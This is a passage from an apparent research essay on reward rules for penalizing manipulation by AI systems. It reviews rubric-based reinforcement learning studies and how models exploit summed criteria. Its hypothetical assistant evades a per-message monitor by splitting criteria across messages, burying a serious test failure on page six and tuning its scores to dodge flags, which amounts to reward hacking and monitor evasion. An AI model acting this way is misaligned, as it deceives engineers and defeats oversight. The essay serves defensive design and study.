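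Cohen and colleagues assume that candidates only disguise themselves. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) models an agent that can either improve or cheat at every level of a series of tests. Cheating takes less effort, so an agent that looks only one step ahead always cheats. But improvement partly carries over to the next level, while an agent that cheats has to start again each time. If each level is only a little harder than the last, an agent that always improves can do better in the long run than one that always cheats. This result is less encouraging for AI training, because a model can usually repeat a trick it has learned with no extra effort.

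### Influence spread over many messages

If a monitor judges each message in a long exchange separately, the assistant faces a series of checks and can start afresh at each one, while the effects on the engineer add up. Stricter thresholds are also less useful here, because the case for them assumes a limit on total disguise, which may not exist across hundreds of messages.

Under the all-must-hold rule, the assistant can divide the criteria between messages. For some weeks it arranges its summaries so that engineers get used to finding everything important on page one, which is deliberate and hidden but does no harm yet. Then it reports a serious failure on page six, under an accurate heading, with a plain notice that page six contains further results. This is harmful but fairly open. The rule permits both steps because each lacks one criterion, even though together they are a deliberate,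 hidden and harmful way to get a faulty release approved.

Spreading influence thinly lowers some scores more than others. The single footnoted failure from earlier scored only 0.3 for intent and 0.1 for harm, but its covertness can still be 0.9 and its incentive 0.8. The three-of-four rule therefore permits it, as does any rule whose coalitions all include intent or harm. The rule "intent or incentive, and covertness or harm" flags it at the first message, because incentive and covertness are enough. However, it also flags small hidden habits that training rewarded and that never add up to any harm.

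Some evidence suggests that judging messages separately misses a good deal. In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a private goal in 1,000 scenarios, such as life planning and shopping advice. Each model talked with a simulated user for four turns, and a judge scored 15 manipulative tactics. Obscuring the issue and reframing the user's view were most common early. Invented facts and false claims of authority peaked in the middle, and emotional blackmail and encouraging dependence came mostly at the end. A monitor that saw only one turn would have missed how each tactic prepared for the next.

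The most blatant tactics, flatly denying facts and doubling down on falsehoods, never appeared in the 13,000 conversations. Yue and colleagues suggest that safety training penalizes these tactics heavily, so models use subtler ones. That would fit the nearest unblocked strategy pattern. But they did not compare the same models before and after safety training, so the models may never have used the blatant tactics. The simulated users are another reason for caution, because Akbulut and colleagues found higher rates of manipulative cues in simulated conversations than in those with real participants.

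Other studies find that a single clean reply is weak evidence about a whole conversation. In *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026), models that seemed robust to a harmful request made all at once became much more compliant when the user spread the same aim over several turns. In that study the user spreads the aim across turns, rather than the model, but a per-message check fails in the same way. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) includes real ChatGPT conversations of two to five turns in which the first reply meets the study's requirements and a later one violates them. The study selected these conversations for that pattern, so they don't show how often it occurs.

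It is better to score the whole course of conduct again at intervals than to add up the message scores. Each interval is scored against what the engineer would have decided with a neutral summary. A running total would also penalize honest assistants, because ten plain arguments with a harm score of 0.1 each add up to 1.0, even if the 0.1 reflects only a judge's caution. Overlapping intervals help, because otherwise an assistant could spread its influence across the boundary between two of them.

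If training rewards a summary before anyone knows whether the release was faulty, the harm score is missing and the rule has one criterion fewer. Prost compares this to treating an infection with only one of several drugs, and recommends holding back rewards until the slow signals arrive. The assistant would then get no reward for an approval until later tests had confirmed it. Training would be slower, but an approval won by hiding a fault would earn no reward if the tests found the fault.

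A developer can also try to remove the reason for spreading influence. Carroll and colleagues describe training a system with a deliberately inaccurate causal model, in which its outputs don't affect certain parts of a person's state, such as their preferences. The system then has no incentive to shift them gradually. They also mention a heavy penalty on influence itself. Neither method is easy to apply to the assistant, because a summary of test results is supposed to change what the engineer believes. The developer would have to separate the beliefs the summary should change, such as which tests failed, from those it should leave alone, such as how carefully the engineer needs to read.

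## What training experiments show about sums, groups and vetoes

Several teams have trained language models under different combining rules and compared the results. Their criteria describe good answers to medical, scientific or writing prompts, and none of the experiments below uses a manipulation verdict. We can't expect effects of the same size for manipulation, because the verdict has four criteria and some of these checklists have about 30. The findings about how training responds when a rule lets easy criteria make up for hard ones do carry over. If a good answer must meet every requirement, then failing any one of them makes it bad. Results that favour requiring every criterion for good answers therefore support "or" rules for manipulation, not a rule that requires all four criteria.

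In all but the oldest of these experiments, training compares several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above average. If all the answers to a prompt get the same score, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

### A weighted sum that made answers worse

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical questions that each came with a checklist. A judge model marked each criterion *i* as met (*s*ᵢ = 1) or not (*s*ᵢ = 0), and the reward was the usual weighted sum:

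reward = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

The study measured the trained models in two ways, using a different judge from the one in training. *Coverage* is the score on the question-specific criteria of HealthBench, a medical benchmark. Training optimizes this kind of score, and published work usually reports it. *Appropriateness* is the score on separate criteria that physicians wrote and training never used. One criterion is whether an emergency referral is clear or buried in text.

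Over three training runs, average coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When the study repeated the training and tested the model every 50 steps, most of the drop in appropriateness came early, from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps.

After training, the model wrote about four times as much. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever," it replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. Two judges who compared pairs of answers without a checklist also preferred the untrained model in medicine, one in 66 percent of the pairs with a clear winner and the other in 94 percent.

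This happens because a sum gives a fixed reward for each criterion, however hard it is to meet. A correct judgement about urgency and a reminder to drink water can earn the same reward, but the reminder takes the model almost no effort. The assistant that lowered its intent score because that lost the least reward was responding to the same kind of incentive.

### Changing the rule and keeping the criteria

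The study's own method, ProRubric, has a language model sort each checklist into two to five groups before training starts. A group counts only if all its criteria hold, and it then earns their combined weight. With *W* for a group's weight and *S* for the product of its yes-or-no scores, the reward is

(W₁S₁ + W₂S₂ + … + W_K S_K) ÷ (W₁ + W₂ + … + W_K)

One question in the training data comes from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria became four groups, covering the emergency (weight 59), possible causes (118), the examinations to expect (36) and clear communication (20). An answer that never recommends urgent care loses all 59 emergency points, even if it meets every other criterion in that group.

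ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short description ending with a *failure clause*, such as "fails if it presents the situation as non-urgent", so it changes the wording as well as the rule. To separate these effects, the study trained one model on groups that kept every criterion word for word, and another with a judge that read the whole original list and gave a single score from 1 to 10.

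| Reward during training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Original criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, one holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric, partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
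| ProRubric, everything in one group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Grouping the unchanged criteria recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points, or about a third. Halving the maximum answer length shortened answers by 42 percent but recovered only 1.1 points, so length alone did not explain the loss.

The new weights were a sensible guess by people who knew what had gone wrong. They tripled the importance of critical criteria, removed the credit for formatting and duplicates, and penalized needless tests, but they didn't help at all. Other weights might still work, and Kleinberg and Raghavan's result suggests that good weights often exist in theory.

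A larger model, Qwen3-8B, gave the same pattern. Its appropriateness was 29.5 with the sum, 45.8 with ProRubric and 47.6 with the holistic score.

Partial credit did as well as strict conjunction, and so did the holistic score, which has no thresholds for individual criteria. The study therefore doesn't claim that strict conjunction is the better rule. In all the successful versions, no criterion adds a fixed amount to the score regardless of the others. This is good evidence against scoring criteria separately and adding them up, but much weaker evidence for non-compensatory rules.

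Every model that the study trained by reinforcement learning also stayed below the untrained model on appropriateness. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the remaining loss to trades between groups, but these are probably not the main reason. ProRubric still adds up the group scores, so a model can make up for failing one group by satisfying another. The version with a single group allows no such trades, yet its appropriateness was no better than ProRubric's. ProRubric's answers still averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training, so even a judge applying the grouped criteria failed to penalize much of the padding.

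The training questions did not cause the problem, because training the same model to imitate a published set of answers to them raised appropriateness to 66.3. The publishers had picked each answer as the best of six by checklist score, so mild selection on such a score need not do harm.

A penalty for drifting away from the original model also helped, but how much it helped depended on the rule. With a light penalty, ProRubric reached an appropriateness of 48.0 and a coverage of 30.5, while the sum reached 27.9 and 27.7. With a penalty four times as strong, the sum's appropriateness rose to 49.3, but its coverage was 28.4, so the model had learned little. Grouping seems to let a designer use a weaker penalty.

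Sums do not always cause a collapse. On a different set of criteria, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. In science, grouping the criteria without rewriting them recovered only about 3 points, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5, so the wording mattered there too. Language models assigned all these scores. The main judge's agreement with physicians' judgements was 0.62 on a standard measure, close to the average physician's 0.65.

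### Testing a rule by editing answers

Before any training, the study tested what each rule would reward. It took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited each in one specific way, and recorded how the reward changed. The table gives the average changes on a 100-point scale.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Original criteria in groups | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |
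| Mention a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Mention only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

A paraphrase shouldn't change the reward, so its effect of about one point indicates how much noise to expect. Under the sum, a model could delete its most important advice, mention one extra item and still gain about 6 points. Grouping removed the reward for mentioning an item. The needless test lowered the reward substantially only with ProRubric's failure clauses, since no original criterion prohibited it. Deleting the key advice lowered the reward only slightly under all three rules, so none of them discouraged it much.

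A company could use the same procedure on a manipulation rule before training its assistant:

1. Collect ordinary summaries of test results, including some that report a failed test.
2. List the tricks the assistant might use, such as adding trivial failures to the footnotes or writing that full results follow. List honest improvements too, such as moving the failed test to the front page.
3. Make a separate copy of each summary for each change, plus a paraphrase that changes nothing important.
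4. Score every copy with the judge that will be used in training, and apply each candidate rule to the scores.
5. Compare the effect of each change with the effect of the paraphrase. For a yes-or-no verdict, count how often each change turns "manipulative" into "not manipulative".

If more summaries pass with a vague note than with the front-page warning, the company should fix the rule or the judge first. The test needs no training run, so a team can repeat it for every rule it is considering.

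The test only covers tricks that someone has thought of. In science, mentioning an item did not raise the score, which would have suggested that the sum was safe, yet appropriateness still fell by 11.2 points. A further edit, adding correct material that nobody had asked for, revealed another incentive. It raised the score by 10.8 points in science and 22.7 in medicine, but also by 18.9 in writing, where appropriateness improved. A large score increase from a trick is therefore a warning, and a team still needs to check what the trained model does.

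### Whether unnamed failures are to blame

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) explain the same kind of decline differently. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science checklists and compared the training judge's decisions with those of three stronger models. With a weak training judge in medicine, all three stronger models rejected 39 percent of the newly credited criteria early in training and 65 percent later. With a strong training judge, the figure stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

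A strong judge did not solve the problem, though. When the three stronger models compared medical answers using the checklist, they chose the trained model's answer on 85.8 percent of prompts, but without the checklist they chose the untrained model's answer on 78.4 percent. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a scale from 1 to 7, but lowered conciseness by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85.

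Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the model fails in important ways because the checklists don't penalize those failures. In their sample, 90.2 percent of the checklist weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 8.6 percent went to avoiding errors or other undesirable content. It is much easier to list the facts an answer should include than every way it can mislead or ramble. The evidence is correlational, and the team trained only one model in each configuration.

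*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports an experiment, relevant to both explanations, that added one criterion to every checklist. To meet it, an answer had to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. The table shows appropriateness with and without this criterion.

| | Original criteria | With the added criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

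Naming the failure gained 8.2 points under the sum, and switching to ProRubric without naming the failure gained 10.8. Doing both gained 17.1 but still left the model 11 points below where it started. Each explanation therefore seems to account for part of the loss.

The table doesn't show how much naming failures and changing the combining rule each contribute. The added criterion nearly duplicates the physicians' criteria, so it partly trains the model on what the evaluation tests. ProRubric's failure clauses also name failures, so switching to ProRubric changes both the rule and what is named. The clearest evidence that the rule matters is the 8.9-point gain from grouping unchanged criteria without naming anything new.

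A better test would train models on identically worded criteria, either summed or grouped. Researchers would train each version several times, with and without extra criteria against errors, irrelevance and padding, and check for failures that none of the criteria cover. If failures missing from the criteria are the main cause, a model trained on the sum with the extra criteria should do almost as well as the untrained model, and grouping should add little. If trade-offs are the main cause, a model trained on the sum should still do much worse than the untrained model, however many failures the criteria cover, since it can make up lost points on other criteria.

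How a team should repair a manipulation rule depends on which explanation is right. If the problem is trade-offs, the team should change how it combines intent, covertness, harm and incentive. But if the criteria leave something out, no combination of the four will stop an assistant from, say, exhausting the engineer with accurate but endless summaries, and the team would need another criterion or a broader definition of harm.

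Mahmoud and colleagues also found a weakness that affects any rule containing an "and". In 36 percent of the cases where a training judge wrongly gave credit, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them. ProRubric uses a single verdict for a whole group of criteria, so its judge could make the same mistake. A team can reduce the risk by having the judge score each criterion separately and using software to apply the "and". The experiments with grouped criteria did not test this.

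### Gates on essential criteria

Some designs keep the weighted sum but make part of it conditional. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, trained a model to answer questions about images and divided each checklist into *essential* and *additional* criteria. The reward is

gate × (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ)

where scores can be fractions. The gate is 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria score at least 0.5 but less than 1. Otherwise it is 1. A separate gate sets the reward to 0 for faults such as endless repetition or mixing languages.

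Suppose the final answer is an essential criterion with a weight of 0.5, and two additional criteria about the reasoning have weights of 0.25 each. A response with correct reasoning and a wrong final answer earns 0.5 from a plain sum but nothing with the gate, because good reasoning can't make up for failing an essential criterion. Once the essential criterion is fully met, the additional ones count as usual, and a high score on one can offset a low score on the other.

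Training with a gated reward raised the average score across 15 benchmarks from 73.5 to between 77.7 and 78.2, depending on the training data. Ordinary training that checked only the final answer raised it to between 76.4 and 77.4. However, Yu and colleagues also changed the criteria, the judge and the scaling of the scores, so the results show that a gated reward can work well in training, but not that the gate caused the improvement.

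### Vetoes that multiply the reward by zero

The evidence for vetoes is more direct. *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) updates the checklist during training. At each step, a judge compares the model's highest-scoring answer with a reference answer that GPT-4.1 wrote in advance. If the model has met a criterion by exploiting its wording, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a new constraint. For instance, one user wanted a sports broadcast script, but the checklist required only a script, so the model returned Python code. The judge then added a constraint that the script be for a broadcast.

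The new constraints act as vetoes. With *v* of them, each scored 0 or 1, the reward is

(share of all criteria met) × c₁ × c₂ × … × c_v

If an answer violates any constraint, the product and the reward are both 0. Li and colleagues compared this method with one that instead averaged the constraints with the other criteria. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and tested it on three benchmarks of instruction following and general quality, where higher scores are better.

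| Training method | Arena-Hard | InfoBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed checklist, averaged | 2.0 | 81.2 | 2.65 |
| New constraints, averaged | 3.4 | 80.8 | 2.80 |
| New constraints as vetoes | 5.3 | 82.9 | 2.91 |
| Vetoes without reference answers | 4.4 | 77.4 | 2.57 |

The vetoes did better than averaging on all three benchmarks. The two runs didn't have exactly the same constraints, because the judge writes them in response to the model's answers, but the comparison still comes closer to isolating the effect of a veto than the experiment with gates does. The result fits the view that a model will learn to violate a constraint if the violation loses only a few points and the model can gain more elsewhere.

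The last row shows the danger of vetoes from an unreliable judge. Without reference answers, the judge was much worse at recognizing exploitation. Human reviewers agreed with 67.1 percent of its decisions, compared with 99.1 percent when it had a reference answer. With the resulting vetoes, the model scored lower than with the fixed checklist on two of the three benchmarks. A mistaken veto removes a good answer's entire score, while a mistaken criterion in an average lowers it by a few points. A company that vetoes any summary with hidden steering should therefore check how often its judge mistakes ordinary layout for hidden steering.

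### Sums that behave like "and"

An older approach keeps the sum but transforms the scores before adding them. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, wanted answers that were both helpful and harmless. They had a reward model for each property, which gave every answer a score *r*. The difference between this score and the score of a reference answer, *r*_ref, determines the probability *p* that people would prefer the new answer on that property:

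p = σ(r − r_ref), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

The method adds the logarithms of these probabilities. Since log p₁ + log p₂ = log(p₁ × p₂), maximizing the sum also maximizes the product. If the judgements are independent, this product is the probability that the answer is good on both properties.

Suppose one answer has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9, and another has 0.45 and 0.99. The raw scores, relative to the reference, are log(p ÷ (1 − p)):

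- first answer: 2.20 + 2.20, or about 4.39
- second answer: −0.20 + 4.60, or about 4.39

An ordinary sum rates the answers equally, because a high score on one property makes up for a low score on the other. The products are 0.81 and about 0.45, so the transformed sum favours the balanced answer by a factor of about 1.8.

The transformation also limits how much a model gains from improving a score that is already high. If the penalty for drifting has a weight of 1, raising a probability from 0.99 to 0.999 makes an answer about 10 times as likely after training with raw scores, but only 1.01 times as likely with transformed scores. Trade-offs remain possible, but even a perfect score on one property cannot raise the second answer's product above 0.45.

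Wang and colleagues tested this on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. At every strength of the drift penalty, training on the transformed sum gave larger joint improvements in helpfulness and harmlessness than training on the plain sum. Models trained on the plain sum usually got worse on one of the two.

In 2025, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues borrowed a similar idea from economics in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*. Economists often assume that an extra unit of something is worth most to people who have almost none of it. The transformation likewise makes the reward very sensitive to low scores and much less sensitive to high ones. Like the log-sigmoid method, it is a compromise, because gains on high scores can still offset a loss on a low one, but the gains must be much larger than the loss.

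### Equal weights with unequal influence

Criteria with equal weights may still have unequal influence on the verdict. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's *reward gain* as the judge's average score when the criterion truly holds minus its average score when it doesn't. In a plain average of *K* criteria, a criterion with gain Δ changes the result by Δ ÷ K on average, not by 1 ÷ K.

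Suppose a judge scores covertness 0.9 on average when it is present and 0.2 when it is absent, but scores intent 0.6 and 0.4 because intent is harder to recognize. The difference, or gain, is 0.7 for covertness and 0.2 for intent. In a weighted sum with equal weights, the presence of covertness therefore raises the total three and a half times as much as the presence of intent.

Rescaling the scores to give every criterion the same gain can make the reward rank answers less accurately. Fan and colleagues tried this with the judge Mistral-7B, using the true answers to set the scaling exactly. The share of answer groups that the reward put in exactly the right order fell from 75.3 to 70.3 percent on one dataset and from 14.9 to 12.4 percent on another. Rescaling also magnifies errors. Raising the gain for intent from 0.2 to 1 requires multiplying its scores by five, which turns a random error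 of 0.1 into one of 0.5.

Their method leaves the gains unequal but limits extreme scores. For each prompt, it splits all the judge's scores into a low and a high cluster, takes the median of each, and clips any score outside the two medians to the nearer one. Each criterion can then add at most the distance between the medians, divided by *K*, to the difference between two answers' overall scores. The share of perfectly ordered groups rose to 77.2 percent on the first dataset and 16.1 percent on the second. Training a model to write with these rewards raised its score on a writing benchmark from 43.3 to 52.2, compared with 45.8 for unclipped scores.

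These ranking tests show that a weighted manipulation score requires checking how strongly the judge reacts to each criterion, as well as choosing weights. They don't show whether clipping protects a critical criterion, because the better answer is by definition the one that meets more criteria. That definition is compensatory, since an answer can make up for failing a critical criterion by meeting others.

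### Dropping criteria at random

Another way to make a sum harder to exploit is to keep changing it. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) remove a random selection of criteria from each checklist at every training step. If *m*ᵢ is 1 for a criterion they keep and 0 for one they drop, the reward is

(m₁w₁s₁ + … + m_K w_K s_K) ÷ (m₁w₁ + … + m_K w_K)

All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same selection of criteria, so their scores remain comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion then works only some of the time.

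The team trained Qwen3 models with an inexpensive judge and tested them on other benchmarks with a stronger one. Without dropout, the stronger judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter model in medicine peaked at 31.2 around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72. The table gives the stronger judge's average scores late in training.

| Model size (parameters) | Medicine, none dropped | About 30% | About 50% | Science, none dropped | About 30% | About 50% |
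|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout never lowered these scores and usually raised them, with little effect on performance in training. It slowed their decline but didn't stop it. In science, the largest model fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. This makes sense because the reward, averaged over many steps, still allows the same trade-offs as the original sum.

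Dropout works less well when criteria are near-duplicates. If three criteria cover the same thing and each has a 50 percent chance of removal, all three disappear together only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria as a block, which further improved the stronger judge's scores at the same dropout rate. Incentive and intent overlap enough that a team might treat them as one block too.

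With only four criteria, randomly dropping one can change the verdict rule. Suppose a team uses the all-must-hold rule but ignores one randomly chosen criterion each time. After the assistant has lowered intent to 0.49, the buried warning still has three high scores, so the team flags it whenever intent is the ignored criterion, which happens a quarter of the time. With a penalty of 10, the assistant loses 2.5 units on average. If it lowers harm as well, it loses only 0.3 units for that change and removes the risk entirely. Its total loss from avoiding the flag is then 0.5, the same as under the three-of-four rule, and the warning remains as well hidden as before.

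### What strict rules cost in learning

Non-compensatory rules resisted particular trade-offs in these experiments. Grouping removed the reward for merely mentioning an item, and vetoes worked better than small deductions. But optimization still damaged the answers under these rules, and softer rules that didn't reward each criterion separately did about as well. Whether strict thresholds are worth using therefore depends partly on how much they slow learning.

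A strict group gives a model little reward for improving on one criterion while it still fails the others. Suppose three criteria have equal weight and each holds independently with probability *p*. Under a sum, making one criterion a percentage point more likely always raises the expected reward by the same amount, which we can call 1. Under a strict group, it raises the expected reward by 3*p*², because the group's reward is three times as large but is given only when the other two criteria also hold.

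| Probability that each criterion holds | Gain under a sum | Gain in a strict group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.43 |

A strict group therefore rewards finishing a nearly complete answer and gives little guidance to a model that is far from one. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, when the whole checklist formed a single group, about two thirds of the training prompts produced answers with identical rewards, so the model could learn nothing from them. Coverage reached 33.5 instead of 35.0. With several groups, the loss was small, and coverage was higher than under the sum. ProRubric scored slightly lower than the sum (61.1 against 62.9) on a benchmark that rewards breadth in scientific answers.

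Thresholds on individual criteria also discard information. When Fan and colleagues replaced Mistral-7B's scores with a yes or no for each criterion, the share of perfectly ordered groups fell from 75.3 to 31.4 percent, partly because so many answers tied. With a better judge, Qwen3.6-27B, the share fell less, from 84.9 to 62.8 percent.

A manipulation penalty could run into the same difficulty under the any-is-enough rule, which flags honest and dishonest summaries alike. The rule "intent or incentive, and covertness or harm" distinguishes between more summaries, and a penalty that grows with the covertness and harm scores would distinguish between even more. Graded penalties are easier to game by trial and error, but partial credit did no measurable damage in the medical experiment. Before training, a team can have the assistant write eight summaries of each set of test results and count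 how often all eight get the same penalty.
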